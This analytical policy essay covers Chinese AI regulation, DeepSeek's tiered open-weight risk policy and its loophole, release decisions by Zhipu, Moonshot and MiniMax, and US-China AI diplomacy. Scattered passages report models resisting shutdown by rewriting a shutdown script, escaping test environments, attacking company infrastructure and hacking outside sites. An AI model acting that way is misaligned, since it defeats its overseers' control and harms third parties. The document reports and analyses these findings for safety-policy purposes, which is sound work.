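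Companies describe regulators as a financial risk in their own documents. When Zhipu applied to list in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations and said it could not be sure that regulators would always find it compliant.

### Travel permits and party branches

The authorities also have power over these companies' staff. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some AI founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials choose whom to restrict by strategic importance, not seniority, according to a summary in Ground News' *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*. The restrictions followed alarm about the loss of technology and talent after the sale of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.

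Requiring some researchers to get a permit before leaving China could affect safety work, though that is not its purpose. These researchers will find it harder to attend a workshop in London or San Francisco on testing frontier models. Officials may also hesitate to let them describe a model's weaknesses to foreigners.

The party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three full members work, and Chinese company law requires firms to support the organisation's activities. All the large developers employ enough people to meet the three-member threshold. Little is known about what these branches do in AI laboratories, and there is no public case of one delaying or approving a model. The CAC's power over launches is much better documented.

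### Captured rules or revocable leniency

The softened drafts could mean that regulators now serve the industry they oversee, or that the state is being lenient for its own reasons and can stop whenever it likes. The 2023 revision fits both explanations, because companies wanted lighter rules and the government wanted growth. Cases in which companies and the government disagreed are more informative.

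Self-driving cars show the limits of companies' influence. Chinese carmakers expected the government to approve certain autonomous driving systems in 2025 and had begun preparing for mass production. In March of that year, three university students died in a crash while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode, and regulators slowed the approvals, The New York Times reported. Xiaomi was one of the companies whose comments, in Sun and Zeng's view, had helped soften the generative AI rules two years earlier, but this influence did not protect it or its competitors from the delay after the crash.

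The stricter rules for minors and the travel limits also suggest that companies have not captured the state. So do the complaints about filing, since companies that had captured the CAC would hardly need to ask it in a scientific journal to explain its refusals. Webster similarly argues that Beijing could have stopped the release of open models such as DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3, and evidently did not think the risk great enough to do so.

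On present evidence, the state could probably withdraw its leniency. Companies seem able to change how a rule works, especially where officials depend on their technical knowledge, but not to stop a rule that the leadership cares about. The weakness of this conclusion is that all the examples of firmness concern children, road deaths, political content or national technology, which the leadership has long cared about. Companies could still have a decisive influence over rules on dangerous capabilities, where they know far more than the regulators and the public is not yet demanding action.

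It would help to settle this if the CAC published the submissions it receives on its drafts. Outsiders could then see whether a company's wording reappeared in the final text and whether the regulator ever rejected a request from Alibaba or Tencent. The AI law should provide a more practical test, because the legislature normally publishes drafts of important laws for comment. Suppose a draft required developers to test their most capable models before using them internally. If the final law dropped this requirement after companies objected, while the economy was healthy and officials were still warning about loss of control, capture would be the more likely explanation. If the law kept it despite their open opposition, it would be hard to argue that the companies were in charge.

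## Whether companies hold back their strongest open models

No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have stopped a developer from releasing a model's weights, so companies decide for themselves what to publish. Some became more restrictive in 2026. Zhipu delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, MiniMax kept some of M4's abilities out of the public version, and DeepSeek set out conditions under which it would not publish weights. Such decisions are better evidence of concern for safety than a signed promise, because a company that holds back a strong model can lose users. But a company may also close a model to earn more from it, or because officials want it to.

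### What a company earns by giving a model away

A developer needs the same scarce chips to train its next model and to run its current one for customers. Webster points out that Chinese start-ups struggle to do both. If a start-up publishes the model's weights, other companies can run the model on their own hardware, which leaves the start-up more chips for training.

Open release also brings attention, which helps start-ups find investors and staff. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it topped a front-end coding ranking, according to Cheung and Wang. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

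A drawback of publishing a model's weights is that other companies can sell access to the same model. Webster reports that Moonshot has responded by seeking a share of the revenue from outside companies that host its models, and that Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.8. If enough hosts pay, their payments offset some of what a developer loses by publishing its weights, so it has less financial reason to withhold them.

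Alibaba's record shows how often a release policy can change for business reasons. In January 2026, Chinese media described a dispute between the company's technical team, which wanted to release all weights, and managers, who cared more about income from paid access. Alibaba kept the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed, published the weights of its largest Qwen 3.8 model, and then kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. The models presumably became more capable with each version, so growing danger cannot explain why Alibaba reversed course twice.

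### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from advanced AI. A day later the summary had disappeared from the company's website, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* ("DeepSeek states for the first time when it will not release weights", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha that gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have wanted to correct the text, or to calm developers who feared it would stop publishing models, but there is no evidence for either. The main rules survive in news reports and saved copies, which show what DeepSeek was willing to promise on 3 December but not necessarily what it will apply to its next model.

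DeepSeek described the policy as an internal framework and wrote that research increasingly suggests frontier models may already be able to cause systemic harm, according to National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* ("DeepSeek releases AI systemic risk management policy", 2026). The company concentrates on four areas:

- **Cyberattacks:** whether a model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
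- **Chemical and biological risks:** whether it would make such weapons easier to design, obtain or use.
- **Harmful manipulation:** whether it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or sway people who make important decisions.
- **Loss of control:** including self-replication, deception, seeking power and resisting changes to a model's goals, according to Beijing News' *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* ("DeepSeek sets thresholds for open release", 2026).

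This list is much closer to what Western safety institutes study than to the content rules for Chinese chatbots. The four areas also closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so DeepSeek may have had European regulators and customers in mind as well as Chinese ones.

The company decides separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to publish the weights, because the filters on its servers do not protect downloaded copies. Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, which DeepSeek commissioned and Concordia AI published on 25 November, shows how much such filters can change a model's behaviour. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 per cent of the time with them.

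DeepSeek requires every model whose weights it plans to publish to be tested without service-level safeguards, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Its evaluators must determine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek releases AI risk policy; its strongest models face stricter review before open release"), distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. The absence of such a tendency is less reassuring when a model's weights are open, because users can retrain the model and change its tendencies.

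For each risk area, DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API. A model with ordinary overall scores can therefore still be in the top tier for hacking.

| Tier | Level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The standard safety assessment |
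| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, protective measures, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release, according to Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek has just rewritten the rules: not every model can be open", 2026). Removing dangerous material from the training data could meet that standard, but a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not.

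In a red-line analysis, evaluators consider how close a model comes to a level of danger that the company should not accept, whatever other models can do. DeepSeek takes its red lines from version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework has five categories of red lines across the four areas and defines risk by where a model runs, who poses the threat and what the model would enable them to do. DeepSeek, China's best-known developer, chose to use these limits, since neither the Shanghai laboratory nor CnAISDA, to which the laboratory belongs, could have imposed them.

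DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the staff who evaluate a model to be independent of those who manage its release, according to ChinaTechNews. This separation protects the test results better than the final decision, because the committee includes people from the teams that build and sell the models. DeepSeek may have created the committee partly in response to the government's April measures on ethics reviews.

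If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* ("DeepSeek discloses AI systemic risk policy and sets red lines for open models", 2026). A pause is easy to reverse, but removing an ability may be harder to do well because the skills that help an attacker find a software flaw also help a programmer fix it.

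DeepSeek also promised that the documentation for each general-purpose model would list the risk areas tested, summarise the results and explain why it released the model. That would be far more than most Chinese developers publish now. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and did not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. The public might therefore learn that an L3 model had passed without being able to check why.

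### How a rival's release can lower the bar

Both reference points depend on what other companies do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the strongest open model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. If DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 65, that model is L2, so DeepSeek has to carry out a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval before it can publish the weights.

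A rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 70. DeepSeek's model still scores 65, but it is now weaker than the strongest open model and drops to L1. The same can happen to a more dangerous model with a score of 82, in two steps:

| Event | Strongest open model | Frontier | Model scoring 65 | Model scoring 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 80 | L2 | L3 |
| A rival publishes weights at 70 | 70 | 80 | L1 | L3 |
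| An American company launches a closed model at 90 | 70 | 90 | L1 | L2 |
| Another rival publishes weights at 85 | 85 | 90 | L1 | L1 |

DeepSeek has not changed either model, so an attacker could do as much with them at the end as at the start. Published weights also stay public, so the score of the strongest open model can rise but not fall.

DeepSeek would still have to test the model that scores 82, and could still refuse to publish it. But its staff would no longer have to compare the model with the red lines, and the committee would not have to approve the release. If the analysis looked difficult, managers could wait for a competitor. The wait might be short, since Moonshot published the weights of two flagship models between July and November.

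Kimi K3.1 Pro, the second of these, scored 55 on a general index on which three leading American models scored 53. A DeepSeek model that scored 54 would beat those three but still rank below Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download. The index does not measure danger in DeepSeek's four areas, so the DeepSeek model's tier could differ in each. But the example shows that a model at the frontier in general ability could avoid the stricter conditions if an equally strong rival were already public.

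ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy has been described as China's first frontier risk policy designed for open weights. If that is correct, the competitors that set the policy's thresholds probably do not follow similar rules. In that case, DeepSeek's red-line analysis would apply only when DeepSeek was ahead of all of them.

### Whether weaker weights add any risk

Supporters of the relative thresholds can reply that once a more dangerous model is public, attackers will use that one, so releasing a weaker model adds little risk. If DeepSeek withheld the weaker model, it would deprive researchers and defenders of a useful tool but would do little to hinder attackers. On this reasoning, a model should drop from L2 to L1 after a rival releases a more dangerous one, because publishing it has become less dangerous.

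The argument works well if the new model is worse at every relevant task, needs the same hardware and has the same weaknesses. It fails when two models are good at different things. Take two invented models, and two tasks that someone planning a biological attack would need help with:

| | Designing the agent | Obtaining materials | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's public model | 90 | 50 | 70 |
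| DeepSeek's new model | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Attacker who uses the better model for each task | 90 | 70 | 80 |

An attacker who has both models gets much better help with the second task, which had been the main obstacle, even though DeepSeek's model adds nothing when judged by average score. DeepSeek rates each risk area separately, so a weak result in biology cannot obscure a strong one in hacking. DeepSeek would also need to compare individual tasks within each area to detect a gain like this one.

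Rankings are an even poorer guide to the risk from models that search for software flaws. MiniMax reported that M4 had found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. A somewhat weaker model might miss most of these and find others. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, so a second model can add risk even if it finds fewer flaws than the first.

If the Zhipu engineer whom Cheung and Wang interviewed is right about computing power, the high cost of running the largest models also offers some protection. A smaller model with a slightly lower score could add considerable risk, because many more people could afford to run it.

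Webster also notes that when Anthropic found alarming abilities in Mythos, it had a team of security experts and a great deal of computing power. An attacker with only the model might achieve much less. This supports the view that a single release often changes little. But models increasingly supply the necessary skill as well. CAICT found that people without expertise obtained working attack code from open models.

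The added-risk argument is weakest when every developer uses it. Each company can truthfully say that its model is at most slightly more capable than the last public one. After ten such releases, attackers may have far more powerful tools, although no single company added much. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights, and calls the threat "serious and growing".

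DeepSeek anticipated part of this problem by requiring staff who estimate a risk to record how severe and likely the harm is, how uncertain they are, what the new model adds, and what it contributes to the total. The last item could lead them to stop a release that the tiers would allow, but no separate condition in L1 requires them to act on it. A simple fix would be to require a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed level of ability, regardless of what competitors had published.

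### What Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax held back

Chinese developers commonly launch a model before releasing its weights. Moonshot took 11 days to release the weights of Kimi K3 and 13 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tencent took 16 days for Hy4. Until the weights are out, the developer is the only seller of the model, so a short delay can be good for business. The cases below stand out because the companies linked them to misuse or had found dangerous abilities in testing.

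| Developer | What it held back | When | Reason or context | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | The weights of GLM-5.3, for a time | 2026 | Cybersecurity risks | Safety, possibly with state pressure |
| Moonshot | Some uses of its models | Reported in December 2026 | To curb misuse | Safety and reputation |
| MiniMax | Some of M4's abilities | December 2026 | Tests had found strong hacking and code-breaking abilities | Safety for the restriction, state pressure for its form |

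Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 is the clearest of these cases because the company withheld the weights and named a specific danger. Zhipu relies on open release to reach American customers, so it risked losing business by waiting. Revenue is therefore a less convincing explanation than it would be for Alibaba, although Zhipu also earned money from paid access while it withheld the weights.

State pressure is harder to rule out. Zhipu took part in the Ministry of Commerce's talks on foreign access to advanced models, and its managers had reason to be careful with a model that was unusually good at hacking, even if no official told them to delay. Zhipu could strengthen the safety explanation by publishing what it changed before it released the weights. The delay did some good if Zhipu used it to remove dangerous abilities through retraining or to give software companies time to fix flaws.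 Otherwise, it only postponed attackers' access to the same model.

Moonshot is a weaker example. According to Ma, it disclosed new restrictions to curb misuse of its models. Hacking is the most likely target, given Kimi K3's weak safeguards and its escape from a British test environment in August. Moonshot therefore had a safety reason to add the restrictions, and it also needed to repair its reputation with foreign customers.

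But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within two weeks of launch. If the new restrictions apply only to its own service, they do not affect anyone who has downloaded the model. They would also lose the company little business, since most customers do not want help with a cyberattack. There is no sign that the state ordered the restrictions.

MiniMax gave up more when it launched M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, in early December, because it kept some abilities out of the general release. Besides breaking encryption schemes, M4 had combined several software flaws to escape its test environment, gain greater privileges on an outside machine and attack the company's own infrastructure. Ma does not list the withheld abilities, but these results would give a developer good reason to restrict hacking.

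Safety is a better explanation for MiniMax's decision to withhold some abilities than for its decision to offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. MiniMax may find Chinese institutions easier to vet, but limiting access by nationality also fits Beijing's wish to keep advanced technology in the country. The account comes from Global Times, a party newspaper, which quotes an academic who calls the new restrictions "self-initiated". The newspaper has an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible, so outside confirmation of M4's test results would be valuable.

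Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently said they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to make open release less risky. This middle course lets a company keep the benefits of openness while responding to the danger. But users may be able to restore the missing ability with further training. A developer can check this before release by hiring experts to try, which would naturally extend the tests that DeepSeek promised to run without safeguards.

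In these cases, companies delayed releases, reduced models' abilities or set conditions for future models. None of the cases shows a company permanently giving up the open release of a flagship for safety reasons. This is still a change from July, when Moonshot published Kimi K3 a day early.

### What the state wants to control

So far, the state has focused mainly on who receives Chinese technology, a concern that only partly overlaps with safety. The Ministry of Commerce's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, which began in June, were about foreign access.

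The ministry's October proposal would require approval for sharing frontier models abroad but grant it automatically to open-source technologies. If the rules also cover access through an API, they could give companies a reason to release dangerous models openly. A company that kept such a model closed and sold access to vetted foreign customers might need approval, while one that gave everybody the weights might not. The exemption protects a successful part of the industry, but it is backwards as a safety measure, because a closed service can cut off a customer who turns out to be an attacker.

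Officials may change their minds if they see open weights as a threat to China itself. Webster doubts that dissidents will be the reason, because China's identity checks and online surveillance already make it hard to reach many people anonymously. He considers a cyberattack more plausible. If someone used a Chinese model to cause a disaster, China could face the kind of blame it received over Covid. A laboratory demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might also alarm the leadership. Even then, Webster notes, officials could require developers to remove dangerous information from the training data instead of banning open release.

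Chinese legal scholars have been preparing a more selective approach for several years. Zhou Hui, Zhang Linghan and Zhang Huibin have argued for tiered governance, with stricter rules for more sensitive models. By late July 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, was explaining the idea to a general audience. Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to settle on three levels: free release for basic models, a security review for frontier models, and only domestic use for the most sensitive. They note that this has not yet reached legislation.

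The third level, "domestic use only", would be difficult to combine with open weights, because any Chinese user could pass on a published file. In practice it would mean a controlled service or contracts with selected institutions, as with the restricted abilities of M4. The ministries, banks and armed forces that want to run models offline could still receive the weights, but they would have to guard them like other secrets.

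The second level could be much more useful for safety, depending on what the reviewers look for. If they considered only whether foreigners might benefit from the technology, they could approve a dangerous model because its methods were already well known. Huang Li's proposed ban is better designed, because it is based on the harm a model's weights could help someone do. But its clause on finding flaws in computer systems, read literally, would cover almost every good coding model, so regulators would have to set a threshold.

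A limit on open releases based on what a model can do would not loosen each time a competitor published a stronger model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu would face the same limit, and none of them could win users from the others by ignoring it, though they could still lose users to developers abroad.

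## How competition with the United States affects safety commitments

Officials and executives in both China and the United States argue against holding back alone because restraint in one country, such as a Chinese limit on open releases or an American slowdown, would not bind developers in the other. This rivalry has helped to weaken promises to pause development, since a company or country that pauses may fall behind. Promises to test models and publish the results have weakened less. Rivalry may even have strengthened some of them, because each government fears the other's models and Chinese companies need foreign customers to trust their products.

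### When restraint pays

Two countries that both want safety can still end up racing, as this example with invented numbers shows. Each country either races or restrains itself, which means slowing development until safety work catches up. The table gives the value of each outcome to the country making the choice.

| Own choice | The other country restrains | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
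| Restrain | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

China and the United States both do best if both show restraint. A country that holds back alone does worst, because it falls behind and is still exposed to accidents with the other country's models.

If *p* is the probability that the other country shows restraint, then restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is above one half. At a probability of 0.4, for example, restraint is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so each country races even though both would prefer a joint slowdown. Verification can solve this problem by raising *p*. If inspectors can show each government that the other has slowed down, restraint becomes the better choice for both.

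If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a country that got far enough ahead could dominate the other, racing would be worth 2 + 3*p*. That is always 1 more than restraint, so each country would race even if it were certain that the other would stop.

Verification helps in this harder case only if a country can respond to what it learns. If the other side catches a cheater after one year and both race from then on, the cheater gets 5 and then 2, a total of 7 over two years. A country in an agreement that holds gets 8 over the same period, and more than the cheater every year after that. Slow inspections could be almost as bad as none, because if detection takes two years, the cheater is ahead until the third year, when both totals reach 12.

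Much of the disagreement about a US-China agreement is over how much either country would gain by racing alone. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued before the May summit that people could misuse a powerful model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developers were in San Francisco or Shenzhen. On that view, winning is worth less because the winner's own model could cause such harm.

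Competition probably weakens promises to pause training the most, because a company that pauses for a long time could lose its market. Publishing a test report takes little time, so a company can do it whatever its rivals do.

### Why neither side will stop alone

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom the Trump administration chose to lead its AI talks with China, stated the American position on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the terms of the example, he put *p* close to zero. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for American Progress that quotes him, offers two readings of the remark: Chinese cooperation might change Washington's mind, or Washington might refuse to pause whatever China did.

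In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause AI development unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

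Chinese officials hold that falling behind is itself a security risk, so they have even less reason to stop first.

Competition with China only partly explains why American developers have retreated from safety commitments. Anthropic would still compete with OpenAI and Google, two of its closest competitors, if every Chinese laboratory closed. Chinese start-ups also compete with one another for the same users and investors. Executives in both countries can cite the national rivalry when appealing to their governments, but some of the competitive pressure on safety commitments would exist without it.

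American companies have paused training unilaterally, but only briefly. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked into other organisations' sites. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. Companies can evidently stop briefly to fix a known fault despite competition. Neither company began a formal, open-ended pause, although both said the industry should coordinate on the pace of development.

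### Chips, copying and access to American models

American policy adds to the pressure on Chinese developers, who train their best models largely on foreign chips in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

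It is hard to predict how this would affect safety. Moonshot would have more time to test each model but fewer chips to test it with, and a stronger financial reason to launch as soon as training ended. The developers' complaint that scarce computing power leads laboratories to skimp on testing has some merit. But scarcity does not excuse a failure to publish, because reporting a finished test requires no further computing power.

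Supporters of chip controls argue that the controls give the United States more time. Graylin and colleagues cite congressional projections that China will not match Nvidia's H200 chip until 2028. A longer lead could make it easier for American companies to show restraint, since a company that is a year ahead can spend three months on safety work and still be ahead. Graylin himself judges that the controls impose real costs, but that further tightening has less and less effect because Chinese companies have learned to adapt. He heard that export controls and trade blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance. The people he met were willing to cooperate on AI but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

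Mixed signals from the United States give them some reason for doubt. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged after the May summit that Trump had announced the sale of certain chips to China. Meanwhile, a House committee had advanced a bill to further restrict China's access to chipmaking tools. A Chinese official could use these signals to support a wide range of estimates of *p*.

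The two countries also dispute whether Chinese companies copy American models through distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies commonly distill their own models, but American developers object when a competitor distills theirs without permission. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of "adversarial distillation", and in September the US government issued a cybersecurity warning about it. China called the accusations of AI theft "groundless", according to The Straits Times.

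A distilled model may lack the original's safeguards, because its developer chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. Distillation also complicates the American case against slowing down. In a report published during the May summit, Anthropic warned that distillation and overseas computing could narrow the American lead to only a few months. But if Chinese models depend heavily on American ones, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers once they had caught up with the last model available to copy. China would gain much from a slowdown only if its developers could advance on their own, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's strong results do not show how much Moonshot relied on distillation.

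Washington has also restricted who may use American models. The June export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 took both models off the market for weeks, according to the Center for American Progress. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that officials were still arguing over the release when China's Z.ai put out GLM-5.2, which matched models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agent tasks. Because GLM-5.2 is open-weight, foreign customers who had lost access to the American models could download it instead.

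In this case one country did restrain itself alone, and it cost an American company sales. But Anthropic could keep developing its next model during the block. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months that June, so a few weeks without foreign sales would not have let Chinese developers overtake American ones. American restrictions were also uneven. Chinese open-weight models are exempt from the government's voluntary framework for frontier releases, so they face fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do.

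The June block supported the Chinese government's warning that a foreign supplier can cut off access at any time, which is an argument for catching up quickly. It also gave Chinese developers a chance to win customers, if those customers thought the models were safe enough to use.

### Fear of American models and the search for foreign customers

Rivalry can advance Chinese safety policy when officials see American AI as a threat. In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned about the danger to China's critical infrastructure and named both OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Straits Times.

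A government that takes this danger seriously needs people who can measure the damage a model could do to a power grid or a bank. Those people could test Chinese models too, but nothing obliges them to, and Chen's warning would also justify building stronger Chinese hacking tools for defence. The Center for American Progress suspects that Chinese leaders see an American laboratory rushing out a model as the most likely source of an uncontrollable AI, and believe their own companies are under control. If so, they have more reason to ask what American companies are doing than to inspect DeepSeek.

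Foreign customers may influence Chinese companies more directly. A growing share of the developers' revenue comes from abroad, and Graylin and colleagues found that firms planning to expand overseas often resist state investment because foreign buyers may distrust a state-owned supplier. A bank in Singapore or Germany could likewise ask for proof that an agent will ignore malicious instructions hidden in an email. There is little public evidence that buyers make such demands, so this is mostly an inference from what the companies stand to lose.

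The recent conduct of Tencent and Moonshot is consistent with foreign demand encouraging safety work. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro itself, a stronger step than adding a filter on its servers. Both companies want foreign users, but this is unlikely to be their only reason, because they also face the prospect of a Chinese AI law.

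Thorbecke argues that Chinese safety research undermines the American claim that China makes a slowdown impossible. A Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early, measurable signs of behaviour that could lead to loss of control. Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, has said that AI systems able to improve themselves will require international cooperation on safety. Each published test gives Americans a little more reason to believe that Chinese developers would join in mutual restraint, although publishing a test is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping training.

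### Amodei's plan and the Chinese objections

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers around the world slow the growth of AI capabilities. He had changed his mind since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

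He did not propose to halt training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. His plan has three parts:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts continuing access much like an employee's. They check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
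3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote in November that they had begun work. The arrangement resembles bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside the bank. It addresses the hardest part of verification, which is finding out how fast a company is advancing in private. Outsiders who see only released models cannot tell, and a limit on training would mean little without that knowledge.

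Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably. ABC News reported that Altman slowed OpenAI's development that month and wrote: "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the companies would be policing themselves, and that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Chinese state media made the same point, but Karpf's criticism shows that people can make it without defending Beijing.

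In China, the main objection was to the terms of a pause. Amodei wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and to maintain export controls on chips. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He called AI a "core sovereignty capability". China's foreign ministry warned that "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI.

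The earlier example treats the two countries as equals, but the offer looks worse to China. Suppose mutual restraint is worth only 2.5 to China, because it would fix China in second place, while its other values stay as they were in the first table. Restraint is then worth 1 + 1.5*p* to China and racing 2 + *p*, so racing is better at every possible value of *p*. Inspections could not solve this problem, because China would prefer racing even if it were certain that the United States would comply.

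The United States could encourage Chinese restraint by offering concessions. The people Graylin met asked most often for the removal of Chinese firms from American blacklists, which Washington could do for a few less sensitive companies and later reverse. Washington could also use export controls to reduce what China gains from racing. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that only narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls can change its calculations. Amodei's position is closer to McGuire's, since he wants talks with China while "holding the line on export controls".

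McGuire's approach is coherent, but it makes Beijing more suspicious that safety is a pretext for keeping China behind. If Washington offers concessions first, China could take the chips and keep racing. A small, reversible exchange would do less harm if either side turned out to be wrong. Washington could, for example, take a few companies off its blacklists in return for safety tests that both countries recognise.

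The two sides agree more about the dangers than about how to address them. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, which published version 3.0 of its safety framework that same week. But China has not proposed placing evaluators inside companies. According to The Straits Times, its standards allow developers to hire outside assessors, and they also provide for outside bodies to test open models. Those tests could detect a dangerous ability after release, but they could not confirm that a laboratory had slowed its training.

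### Three summits in seven months

The two governments first held official talks on AI in May 2024, and later that year they agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. They then had no formal talks on AI risks for two years, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time.

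| Meeting | What it produced on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | An agreement to start a government dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue channel, a channel for handling AI incidents and a plan to meet again in November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | An understanding that humans should stay involved in military AI decisions, and a general call to prevent AI risks |

China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue on 19 May, according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent wanted it to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly, calling for both countries to "check brakes before setting off". *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, a review by the American think tank CSIS, found that the leaders had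 touched only lightly on AI.

Bessent also said that the United States could hold these talks because "we are in the lead". ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture* treats that lead as a condition for the talks. This is an odd basis for a lasting agreement, because if American officials will talk only while they are ahead, the talks could end when China catches up, just when both countries have models dangerous enough to need them.

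Chinese scholars mostly recommended modest cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and proposed joint exercises, a way to report incidents and exchanges on testing methods. She warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported sharing test methods and incident reports if both sides shared equally, but said China would not accept rules that Washington alone defined.

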